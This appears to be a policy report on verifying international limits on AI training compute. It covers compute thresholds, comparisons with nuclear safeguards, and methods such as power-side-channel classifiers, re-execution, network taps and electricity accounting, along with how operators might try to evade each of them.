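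These are prices for running a finished model, which can fall without any change in the compute needed to train one. The seller may have newer chips, a smaller model or a thinner profit margin. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of ability falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that varied even more, from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

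*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes an attempt to separate the causes for open-weight models, which attributes a factor of about 1.3 a year to hardware and about 3 a year to better methods. The estimate for methods is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, but this is weak confirmation because the 90 percent interval on the science test runs from 1.5 to nearly 7.

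The 13-fold figure is more useful for judging what a hidden cluster could do with a model it already has. If the entire fall in price came from needing less computing per answer, the same chips could do 169 times as much work of the same quality after two years. The true figure must be lower, because better chips and thinner profit margins explain part of the fall.

### Computing after the initial training

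Developers now do much of their work on a model after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many models can also use more computation on each answer by working through a problem at length.

Epoch AI lists an estimate that a single technique of this kind usually improved a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times. A model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore perform like one pretrained with 10²⁵. Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate how fast these gains are growing.

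A rule can count reinforcement learning as training, as the MIRI draft does. But letting a model think longer doesn't change its weights, so a limit on training compute does not cover it. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that if longer thinking made a permitted model dangerous, governments might have to monitor the use of models as well as their training. If the extra thinking needed a lot of compute, however, it could run only on large clusters that inspectors already monitored.

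### A threshold after two years

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a run at a fixed compute limit will in two years match one that uses g² times as much compute today. The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column gives the number of chips that could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run using today's methods in 100 days, assuming chips get no faster.

| Yearly gain | Basis | What 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth | Chips to match today's 10²⁶ run |
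|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10²⁴ | 28,900 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3,200 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁶ | 290 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 110 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 8 |

The last row is hard to believe and mainly shows how badly the highest estimates extrapolate. But even the threefold rate cuts the number of chips by almost 90 percent, and at the tenfold rate the limit would allow the equivalent of more compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

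Small clusters may gain less from algorithmic progress than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested old and new designs at different scales and found that the new designs' advantage grew with compute. In one example from the paper, cited by Epoch AI, the gain was 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress has come from using a few good designs at ever larger scale, which a group with 290 chips cannot do. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the limit in the table.

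### Compute thresholds in three rules

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have already chosen some numbers:

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer takes on extra duties |
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP in training | Developer reports to the government |
| Same order | Cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Owner reports to the government |
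| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Same draft | 10²² FLOP in training | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Same draft | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban above this level |
| Same draft | 10²⁴ FLOP in training | Ban above this level |

The two cluster thresholds differ by a factor of more than 6,000. A cluster at the American threshold would have about 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples and could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. An owner with half as many chips could have finished the same run in 58 days without having to report the cluster. Only the separate rule on training runs would have covered the run.

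The MIRI draft also sets a memory limit, which covers any cluster whose accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Kimi K3's file is about 1,560 gigabytes, so any cluster that could hold the whole model in accelerator memory would be covered. A one-terabyte model would still fit on a cluster small enough to go undeclared.

Each rule has its own procedure for revision. The EU act lets the European Commission update its threshold but, as Ansari points out, gives no formula. The American order directed the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China,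 so either country could block a lower limit.

People also disagree about whether thresholds should rise or fall. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, while Barnett argues that thresholds must fall as training becomes more efficient. Both can be right, because the thresholds have different purposes. The EU threshold is meant to select unusually powerful models for extra duties. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a threshold that stays fixed covers more and more models. A ban on dangerous abilities needs a falling threshold, because the minimum compute needed to produce those abilities is shrinking.

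### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

Supporters of compute limits can reply that a threshold does not have to be permanent, since an agreement could lower it every year. For now, compute separates the largest projects from the rest. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than 90,000 times as much as 16 H100s.

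That gap is real, but an ability does not become safer when the leaders move on to something better. A group with one hundredth of a leader's budget could repeat the leader's training run after about three years if it kept replacing its chips, with chips improving by 49 percent a year and methods improving threefold. If methods improve tenfold a year, it would take 20 months.

Many owners also have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is still about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four weeks.

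A schedule for lowering the threshold also soon reaches a single chip if it starts low. Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods improve threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. A threshold of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after two and a half. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would fall below one chip in 14 months. The draft starts with some margin, since 16 chips need years to reach its 10²⁴ limit, but sudden advances could eliminate it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

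Lowering the threshold also adds sites to inspect. One percent of the world's AI chips is now around 500,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how many sites that many chips could fill if each site held exactly the threshold amount, and how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find clusters of each size.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Most sites that 500,000 could fill | Difficulty of finding them |
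|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 500 | Unclear |
| 100 | 5,000 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 31,250 | Challenging |
| 5 | 100,000 | Harder still |

The real numbers would be much lower, because most chips are in large data centers. For comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because lower thresholds are increasingly infeasible, though they think it might have to be cut to eight. So their threshold reflects what inspectors could manage as well as what might be dangerous.

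An agreement could try to slow changes in the danger point as well as adjust to them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, while both keep adding chips. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it cheated after two years of chip growth, it would need 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to detect the breach and respond. In the paper's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months.

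The dates depend on Gan's assumptions, including that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI measures 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of new chips, so the actual dates might be later. A cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, would delay them further.

Better training methods would shorten the time a cheater needed even if nobody made another chip. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research on them, and governments would check compliance mainly through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower reports.

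## Why a counted chip does not reveal its use

An agreement that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP restricts what chips compute, but a chip ledger records only which chips exist, where they are and who owns them. Nuclear accounts reveal more, because a measurement of uranium also shows roughly what its owner can do with it.

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel at 3 to 5 percent, and weapon designers prefer about 90 percent. The chemical form further narrows the possible uses. Enrichment plants work with uranium hexafluoride, reactor fuel is usually an oxide, and a bomb needs metal. To make a weapon from 4 percent fuel, a government would have to convert the material, enrich it in centrifuges and convert it again. That takes large equipment and time, so the IAEA's conversion times are months for such fuel but only days for highly enriched metal.

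Uranium also keeps its composition, so inspectors can measure its enrichment after the fact. In January 2023 IAEA inspectors made an unannounced visit to Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow and found two groups of centrifuges connected in a way that Iran had not declared. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared production only up to 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations.

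Nuclear safeguards face a similar problem, known as misuse of a declared facility. A reactor operator could irradiate undeclared uranium and extract the plutonium. The accounts of declared material would still balance, because the undeclared uranium never entered them. Inspectors look for misuse by checking the plant's design, its power output and the dust on its surfaces. They have a reasonable chance of finding it because the process produces plutonium and leaves physical traces.

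### One chip, many jobs

Accelerators have no equivalent of uranium enrichment levels to indicate their intended use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) trained and ran 17 language models on a single Nvidia H200 and used the same chip for 25 workloads unrelated to AI. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine types of Nvidia GPU for AI, physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and image rendering. Weather forecasters can also use such chips.

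A chip can switch jobs by loading a different program, which takes minutes at most for many workloads. In experiments reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a GPU alternated between training a small model and answering requests, with some training episodes lasting 5.1 seconds. An inspector who arrived the next morning would find the chip unchanged, and the operator would control any log of what it had done.

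A company can therefore divert chips without moving them. Suppose it declares 10,000 accelerators as answering customers' requests. Demand falls at night, so the company uses them for eight hours every night to train a prohibited model. With chips like those in the earlier examples, the secret run would reach 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. Every chip would still be in its declared rack with the right serial number, and the company's inventory would be correct and complete.

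To catch this company, inspectors would have to measure use. Researchers call this workload verification and have proposed several ways to do it:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Chip-hours, chip types, customers' identities | How much computing each customer rented | Cloud companies already keep them |
| Workload classification | Traces of power, temperature, memory use or network traffic | A label such as "training" or "undeclared" | Researchers have tested it on single chips and small servers |
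| Re-running declared work | Inputs, weights, settings and the claimed output | A match or a mismatch | Works for inference in experiments, less developed for training |
| Network monitoring | All data crossing a boundary | Fingerprints that inspectors can query later | Parts are on sale, but the full system is still a design |
| On-chip metering | The chip's own count of its operations | A signed total | Counters exist, but not in a form that rivals could trust |

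### Billing records

Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses, of what type and for how long, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as usable now. They give an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have used for training. Under the assumptions above, one chip-hour is 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A provider could add up each customer's hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at anyone's code or data.

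A customer who rents from several providers would stay below each one's warning level unless the providers pooled their records and checked their customers' identities. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a precedent by requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities.

Usage records are also much weaker evidence when the provider and the user are the same. A cloud company has some reason to bill accurately, and its customers can dispute the bill. A company or government that runs its own data center writes its own usage records, so they are just another declaration. Even honest records usually show only that a customer used the chips, not whether it trained a model.

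### Recognizing training from outside

During training, chips repeatedly work through a batch of examples, exchange results and update the weights. Answering requests involves no updates, so the chips draw power in a different pattern. Ansari describes classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using readings of power, network traffic and chip activity. But the operators in that data were not hiding anything, and Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators trying to hide what their chips were doing.

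In one of several tests that followed within months, Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier in response. It caught every disguise it had already encountered. In the hardest round, where the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, it detected only 43 to 87 percent of training under new disguises. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, with at least 99.6 percent detected on servers with up to eight chips.

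An operator who controls a chip's software can falsify its readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that inspectors could own. They clamped it around the H200's power cables and recorded the current 10 million times a second. A classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing, with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. An improved classifier detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, or at least 98 percent of the time with an extra rule.

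Metering the power of a whole building would be simpler than putting a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found escaped detection for a full day in 13 percent of runs, but in small experiments it needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. The detection results depend on a simulation of data-center power, since they had no measurements from a real building. Some work other than training, including certain ways of processing requests in bulk, also uses power in a similar rhythm.

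All these classifiers are designed to detect training. Kimpson's November 2026 paper describes a way to detect any activity the operator has not declared, which is closer to how safeguards work. He recorded the current in one H200 while it did its declared work, and set a program to flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that he scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not itself prove a violation.

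The method needs good recordings of everything the operator is allowed to do. If one permitted kind of work is missing, the alarm may sound almost constantly. A contaminated recording is worse, because the monitor can miss hidden training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag. When the reference came from a single day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days.

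These results are encouraging but come from limited testing. Gargiulo and Kulp's study and Kimpson's study each used a single H200 hosted by Amodo Design, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Of his 8.8 hours, the chip spent less than half an hour on inference and was idle for the rest.

False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training samples. If inspectors ran it every 30 seconds on 100,000 chips that were not training models, it would raise nearly 9 million false alarms a day. Because a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, inspectors could combine results across chips and over time. That would remove random errors, but not errors caused by non-training work that consistently resembles training. Even a correct label would not show whether the model being trained is a permitted one.

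### Running declared work again

Inspectors can learn much more by rerunning a job. The operator hands over the input, the model's weights, the software settings and the output it claims to have produced. If the inspectors get the same output on their own computer, the operator's record of the job is probably true.

AI chips often give slightly different answers to the same calculation because they round numbers and may add them in a different order. With three significant digits, for instance, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. If inspectors have to tolerate such differences, a dishonest operator can hide some things in them.

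*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this variation is predictable. Two chips of the same model produced results identical to the last bit when they ran the same software and processed the same number of requests together, except in a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor, so inspectors may not need the operator's hardware. The only changing detail an operator must record is how many requests the chip was processing together, which adds almost no overhead. An earlier method, which made chips give the same answer regardless of that number, slowed them by about 20 percent.

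Language models also choose words partly at random. *DiFR* (2025) deals with this by giving both sides the same random numbers, and reports that the method can detect even subtle errors in a provider's settings. The paper did not test speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a quicker method drafts text for the main model to check.

Training is harder to repeat because a run can occupy thousands of chips for months. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides the further training of an existing model into blocks and records fingerprints at the boundaries between them. A customer can then re-run only a few blocks in a trusted execution environment. The method tolerates small rounding differences. It could in principle apply to larger runs, but adjusting an existing model is a much smaller job than training a leading one from scratch.

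Re-running only a random sample of records reduces the computation inspectors need. If they check n records and all are correct, they can be 95 percent confident that less than about 3/n of all records are false. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from June 2026, applies this to an imaginary fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If inspectors checked 10,000 requests and found no errors, the limit at the same confidence would be 0.03 percent, which is about 5 million requests a day, or the work of 60 GPUs. A model like Kimi K2 can run on 16 chips.

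Inspectors can re-run declared work to check that it is correct, but an undeclared job leaves no record to re-run. Re-running does help them calculate how much other work a chip could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, on Nvidia's A100, total energy use alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the chip's entire declared capacity, while re-running and other restrictions cut the possible hidden work to about 6 percent of that capacity.

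### Watching the network

Inspectors could find work that the operator did not declare by monitoring the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable between a group of chips and the outside world. An optical splitter copies the light in each cable to a device that computes fingerprints of the traffic. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data.

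Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The operator must produce data that match them and re-run declared jobs to show where the data came from. If a hidden job had sent its results through the cable, some of the traffic would not match any declared job.

This cannot expose a job whose results stay inside the building. Inspectors could periodically make the operator fill the chips' memory with random data, which would erase any hidden model. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's report on Amodo Design's first experiments with H200s, puts a full wipe of Nvidia's newer GB200 at about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write. Leaving out the disks would cut this to an estimated 43 minutes. A daily wipe of that length would take up 3 percent of the machine's time, but a hidden model could survive on the disks.

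Automated stock-trading networks already use taps, and such devices can handle 800 gigabits per second or more, according to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. It is less clear whether splitters would work on the much busier links between chips. For inference, inspectors may be able to avoid those links by drawing a boundary around a few hundred chips and tapping only the cables that cross it. A large training run needs a much bigger boundary, or taps on the internal links. Nobody had built the full system by mid-2026. Cankaya and colleagues expected at the time that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

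### Counters on the chip

A chip that reliably counted its own operations would give inspectors the most direct measurement. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Ansari points out that Nvidia designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them. They might serve a regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

More secure designs exist only as proposals. In one, thousands of small circuits each hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and the owner needs a new license when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design encloses a separate processor with the chip to monitor the chip's instructions and data. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

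A reliable counter would establish how much a chip had computed, which billing records from a self-owned data center cannot do. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would also need to know which chips had worked on the same model and which operations belonged to training. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the feature would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. In November 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring software did not yet exist.

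*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* doubts that two rival governments would ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could plant a hidden flaw that would be hard to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore recommends that each side use its own computers and compare the results. This seems more realistic for an agreement that has to start with chips already in use.

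### Keeping the work secret

Inspectors would need assurance about work whose code, data and weights may be commercial or military secrets. Baker and colleagues consider only methods that could keep this information confidential, and warn that careless verification could expose it.

Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem. Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol lets a state request limits on what inspectors see, known as managed access. The state can do this to stop weapon-relevant information from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The limits must still let the Agency obtain credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on at the site. For example, an operator might cover a machine or turn off computer screens while inspectors wipe nearby surfaces to test for traces of uranium.

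A power probe is the nearest AI equivalent to wiping a surface for dust, because it can reveal the type of work without showing the model. But it may reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to reconstruct models' designs and weights, and even users' text. Their own classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings per second, so inspectors may not need such detailed recordings. Their experiments did not test how much a coarser recording would still reveal.

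The secret weights and data can't be redacted when work is re-run, because the inspectors' computer needs them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes re-running the work in a sealed room at the data center. Both sides install computers there and re-run the selected work separately. Only a short verdict in an agreed format leaves the room, and the operator can check every message before the inspectors receive it. A deliberately triggered fault could still leak one bit of information, so the draft suggests agreeing in advance how many faults are acceptable.

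A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, could make the sealed room unnecessary. The draft cites a measurement of 803 GPU-seconds to prove one request to a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 GPUs, or 0.05 percent of the fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, they would limit violations in the fleet to 0.028 percent. According to the draft, proofs for a model 100 times larger should take ten times as much computation, which would still be practical for inference. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical means of verification exists, so rules on training compute depend on developers' own reports.

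A proof or a re-run can show that the declared model produced the declared answer, but deciding whether the answer broke a rule may take judgment. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is easy. To decide whether a customer was using it for a prohibited purpose, software in the sealed room would have to read and interpret the customer's request.

A mismatch would also need an explanation, since it might come from cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. Under the draft, both sides would agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, until they can tell an error from a violation. A company might accept this for ordinary customer requests. A defense ministry would be much more likely to stop after the first step, and inspectors could not tell whether it was protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a prohibited training run.

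## Electricity as a metered stand-in for compute

A defense ministry that refuses to show inspectors its code still has to power its chips. Energy is conserved, so every kilowatt-hour that enters a data center either leaves again or stays inside, and chips store almost none. They turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which fans and pumps carry out of the building. An inspector could therefore draw up a balance much like the one for uranium:

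electricity bought + electricity generated on site − electricity sold on − net battery charging = heat removed

Both the electricity entering a data center and the heat leaving it can be measured. Utilities already meter large customers for billing, and a good billing meter is accurate to about 0.2 percent, slightly better than the 0.3 percent that the IAEA expects for a uranium fuel plant's material balance. Engineers can calculate the heat from the flow of cooling water and its rise in temperature, as the IAEA does at some research reactors. A data center drawing 100 megawatts (MW) would need to pump about 2.4 metric tons of water per second through its cooling system if each pass warmed the water by 10 degrees Celsius.

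Both the utility and the customer also keep records of electricity use. The utility loses money if the meter reads low and the customer loses money if it reads high, so each has a reason to dispute an error that favors the other. Comparing their records is like comparing the shipper's and receiver's weights for a drum of uranium. The bills go back years, whereas somebody would have to reconstruct the opening inventory of a chip ledger.

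But this balance accounts for energy, not the computation that the agreements under discussion limit. A chip gives off heat whether it is training a prohibited model or doing pointless arithmetic. Uranium accounts don't have this gap because they record the material that a bomb needs.

### From kilowatt-hours to FLOP

To turn an electricity bill into an amount of computation, an inspector needs two more numbers:

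FLOP = metered energy ÷ overhead factor × useful operations per joule

The overhead factor is the site's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computers. The rest runs the cooling and lighting or is lost in transformers. Useful operations per joule is the number of operations per second a chip achieves in practice, divided by the power it draws plus its share of the power used by the server and network. A joule is one watt for one second, so a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

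The table works through the calculation for a 100 MW site that runs at full power for 30 days, using illustrative round numbers. The last column repeats the calculation for a chip that does three times as much computation with the same power.

| Step | First chip | Chip three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Metered energy | 72 gigawatt-hours (2.6 × 10¹⁴ joules) | 72 gigawatt-hours |
| Energy reaching the computers (overhead factor 1.2) | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ joules | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ joules |
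| Power per chip | 1.4 kilowatts | 1.4 kilowatts |
| Useful speed per chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| Useful operations per joule | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 8.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Number of chips | about 60,000 | about 60,000 |
| Total computation | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Both sites would receive the same electricity bill. But if each had spent the month on a single training run, only the second site's run would have passed the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order.

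The first column roughly describes a building full of H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is about 40 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak. Newer chips draw more power and perform far more computation. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses 145 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia specifies 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW data center for its newest system, Vera Rubin, or 2.5 kilowatts of site power each. The next table uses Nvidia's peak speeds for that site and assumes 40 percent utilization for 30 days.

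| Arithmetic | Peak speed of the site (FLOP per second) | Computation in 30 days | Compared with the first chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.7 times |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 times |
| 4-bit (training) | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 24 times |

The threefold improvement in the example is therefore realistic even if the developer uses only 16-bit arithmetic. The bottom rows are high estimates, because some training steps need more digits and chips may not reach the same utilization at lower precision. Still, an inspector who knew only that the site had used 72 gigawatt-hours could misjudge the amount of computation by a factor of ten or more.

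### The same megawatt at different sites

Real data centers differ almost as much as the examples do. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for five American sites and one Chinese site. The Chinese estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and includes a building that should open this month. IT power is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, so the overhead factor does not affect these figures.

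| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 216 | 104,000 | 480 |

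New Carlisle, which runs Amazon's own chips, draws a quarter more power than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity. Horinger gets about 40 percent as much computing capacity from each megawatt as Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware reported a similar gap between single systems in 2025. Huawei's CloudMatrix used about four times the power of Nvidia's GB200 rack and was about 2.3 times less efficient.

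These differences would make electricity an awkward unit for a treaty. If the United States and China each agreed to limit AI computing to one gigawatt, the United States could power about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and China about 480,000. China would probably reject such a cap, or accept it only while it expected to catch up in efficiency.

A fixed cap would also loosen every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so the computation possible under the cap would double in about two years. Better training methods would further increase what developers could achieve under the cap.

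Epoch AI has to convert power to computing capacity without a meter reading. It estimates Horinger's power from satellite images, the cooling equipment on the buildings and company disclosures, then calculates computing capacity from that estimate and the chips it believes are inside, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. If Huawei had installed a more efficient chip, the buildings might look the same from above and the estimate would be too low.

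Even when inspectors know exactly which chip is running, its energy use per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on Nvidia's A100 and found that it varied 13.5-fold with numerical precision and almost twofold with the values the chip was multiplying. When idle, the card drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on its recent activity.

An operator can exploit this slack. In another experiment, Kimpson and colleagues matched pairs of runs by total energy. One run in each pair did only the declared work, while the other also did hidden work equal to 19 to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. Re-running the declared work would reduce the slack substantially only if inspectors knew the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use. These results are for one chip, and an operator has more freedom in a whole data center because it can choose which chips do which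 work.

### Power accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify* proposes a less ambitious use of the meter, which it calls power accounting. Inspectors calculate how much power the data center should draw from the declared number and type of chips, then compare this with the metered draw. An excess suggests that the data center contains undeclared chips. This method avoids the conversion to FLOP because it estimates only how much equipment is running.

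At the 100 MW site, the power used by about 60,000 declared chips accounts for the full meter reading. If the meter showed 105 MW, the unexplained 5 MW could power about 3,000 more chips, each needing 1.4 kW plus its share of the overhead. Those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in 100 days. They would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days.

Hot weather could produce the same reading. If the cooling system worked harder and the overhead factor rose from 1.20 to 1.26, the site would draw 105 MW with no extra chips. The meter's 0.2 percent error corresponds to only about 120 chips, so most of the uncertainty is in the expected power draw.

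Published averages are too rough to establish what share of a particular data center's power goes to its chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40 percent of the power in leading AI data centers, while Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50 to 60 percent for the very large sites that cloud companies run. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 100 MW would supply about 57,000 of them at a 40 percent share and 86,000 at 60 percent. Inspectors would have to calibrate each building by watching the operator run a known set of chips at full load and recording the power draw in different weather.

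*Mechanisms to Verify* warns that the comparison is difficult where a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers. The expected power draw then depends on which machines are busy, and only the operator knows that. Brookings reports that servers use about 60 percent of the electricity in data centers generally and around 75 percent in large ones optimized for AI, so the mix of equipment also changes the overhead.

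An operator could also hide extra chips without exceeding the expected maximum by leaving some of the declared ones partly idle. If the 60,000 declared chips drew on average only 80 percent of their full power, nearly 12,000 undeclared ones could run under the 100 MW ceiling. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how much work the declared chips had done. Baker and colleagues suggest looking both for chips that draw more power than their declared work needs and for declared work that runs unnecessarily slowly. Hidden work on extra chips would tend to cause the excess power draw, and hidden work on the declared chips could cause the slowdown.

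A meter can give an upper limit on compute with some confidence. A building with a 1 MW supply and no other source of power cannot run more than about 400 Vera Rubin GPUs. This limit is looser than it sounds, because at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization those GPUs would need only about four days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of them would draw about 40 kW, less than many fast chargers for electric cars. A meter at the gate of a large data center could not distinguish that draw from the rest of the load.

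Power readings are most informative when they should be close to zero. If an agreement required a country to shut down a data center, inspectors could check the supply cables without seeing any code, and the factors for converting power to compute would hardly matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the last resort when other monitoring leaves doubt. It describes an arrangement in which every chip is in a monitored facility, where the operator can cut power to all the chips there from a single point. This would also interrupt access to hospital records or bank transactions on other servers in the same building, unless someone had moved them first.

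### False alarms and slow meters

Power accounting is meant to reveal extra chips, while other methods are meant to identify training from its pattern of power use. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for power-based detection of training, and that regulators would need these rates before they could base decisions on such detection.

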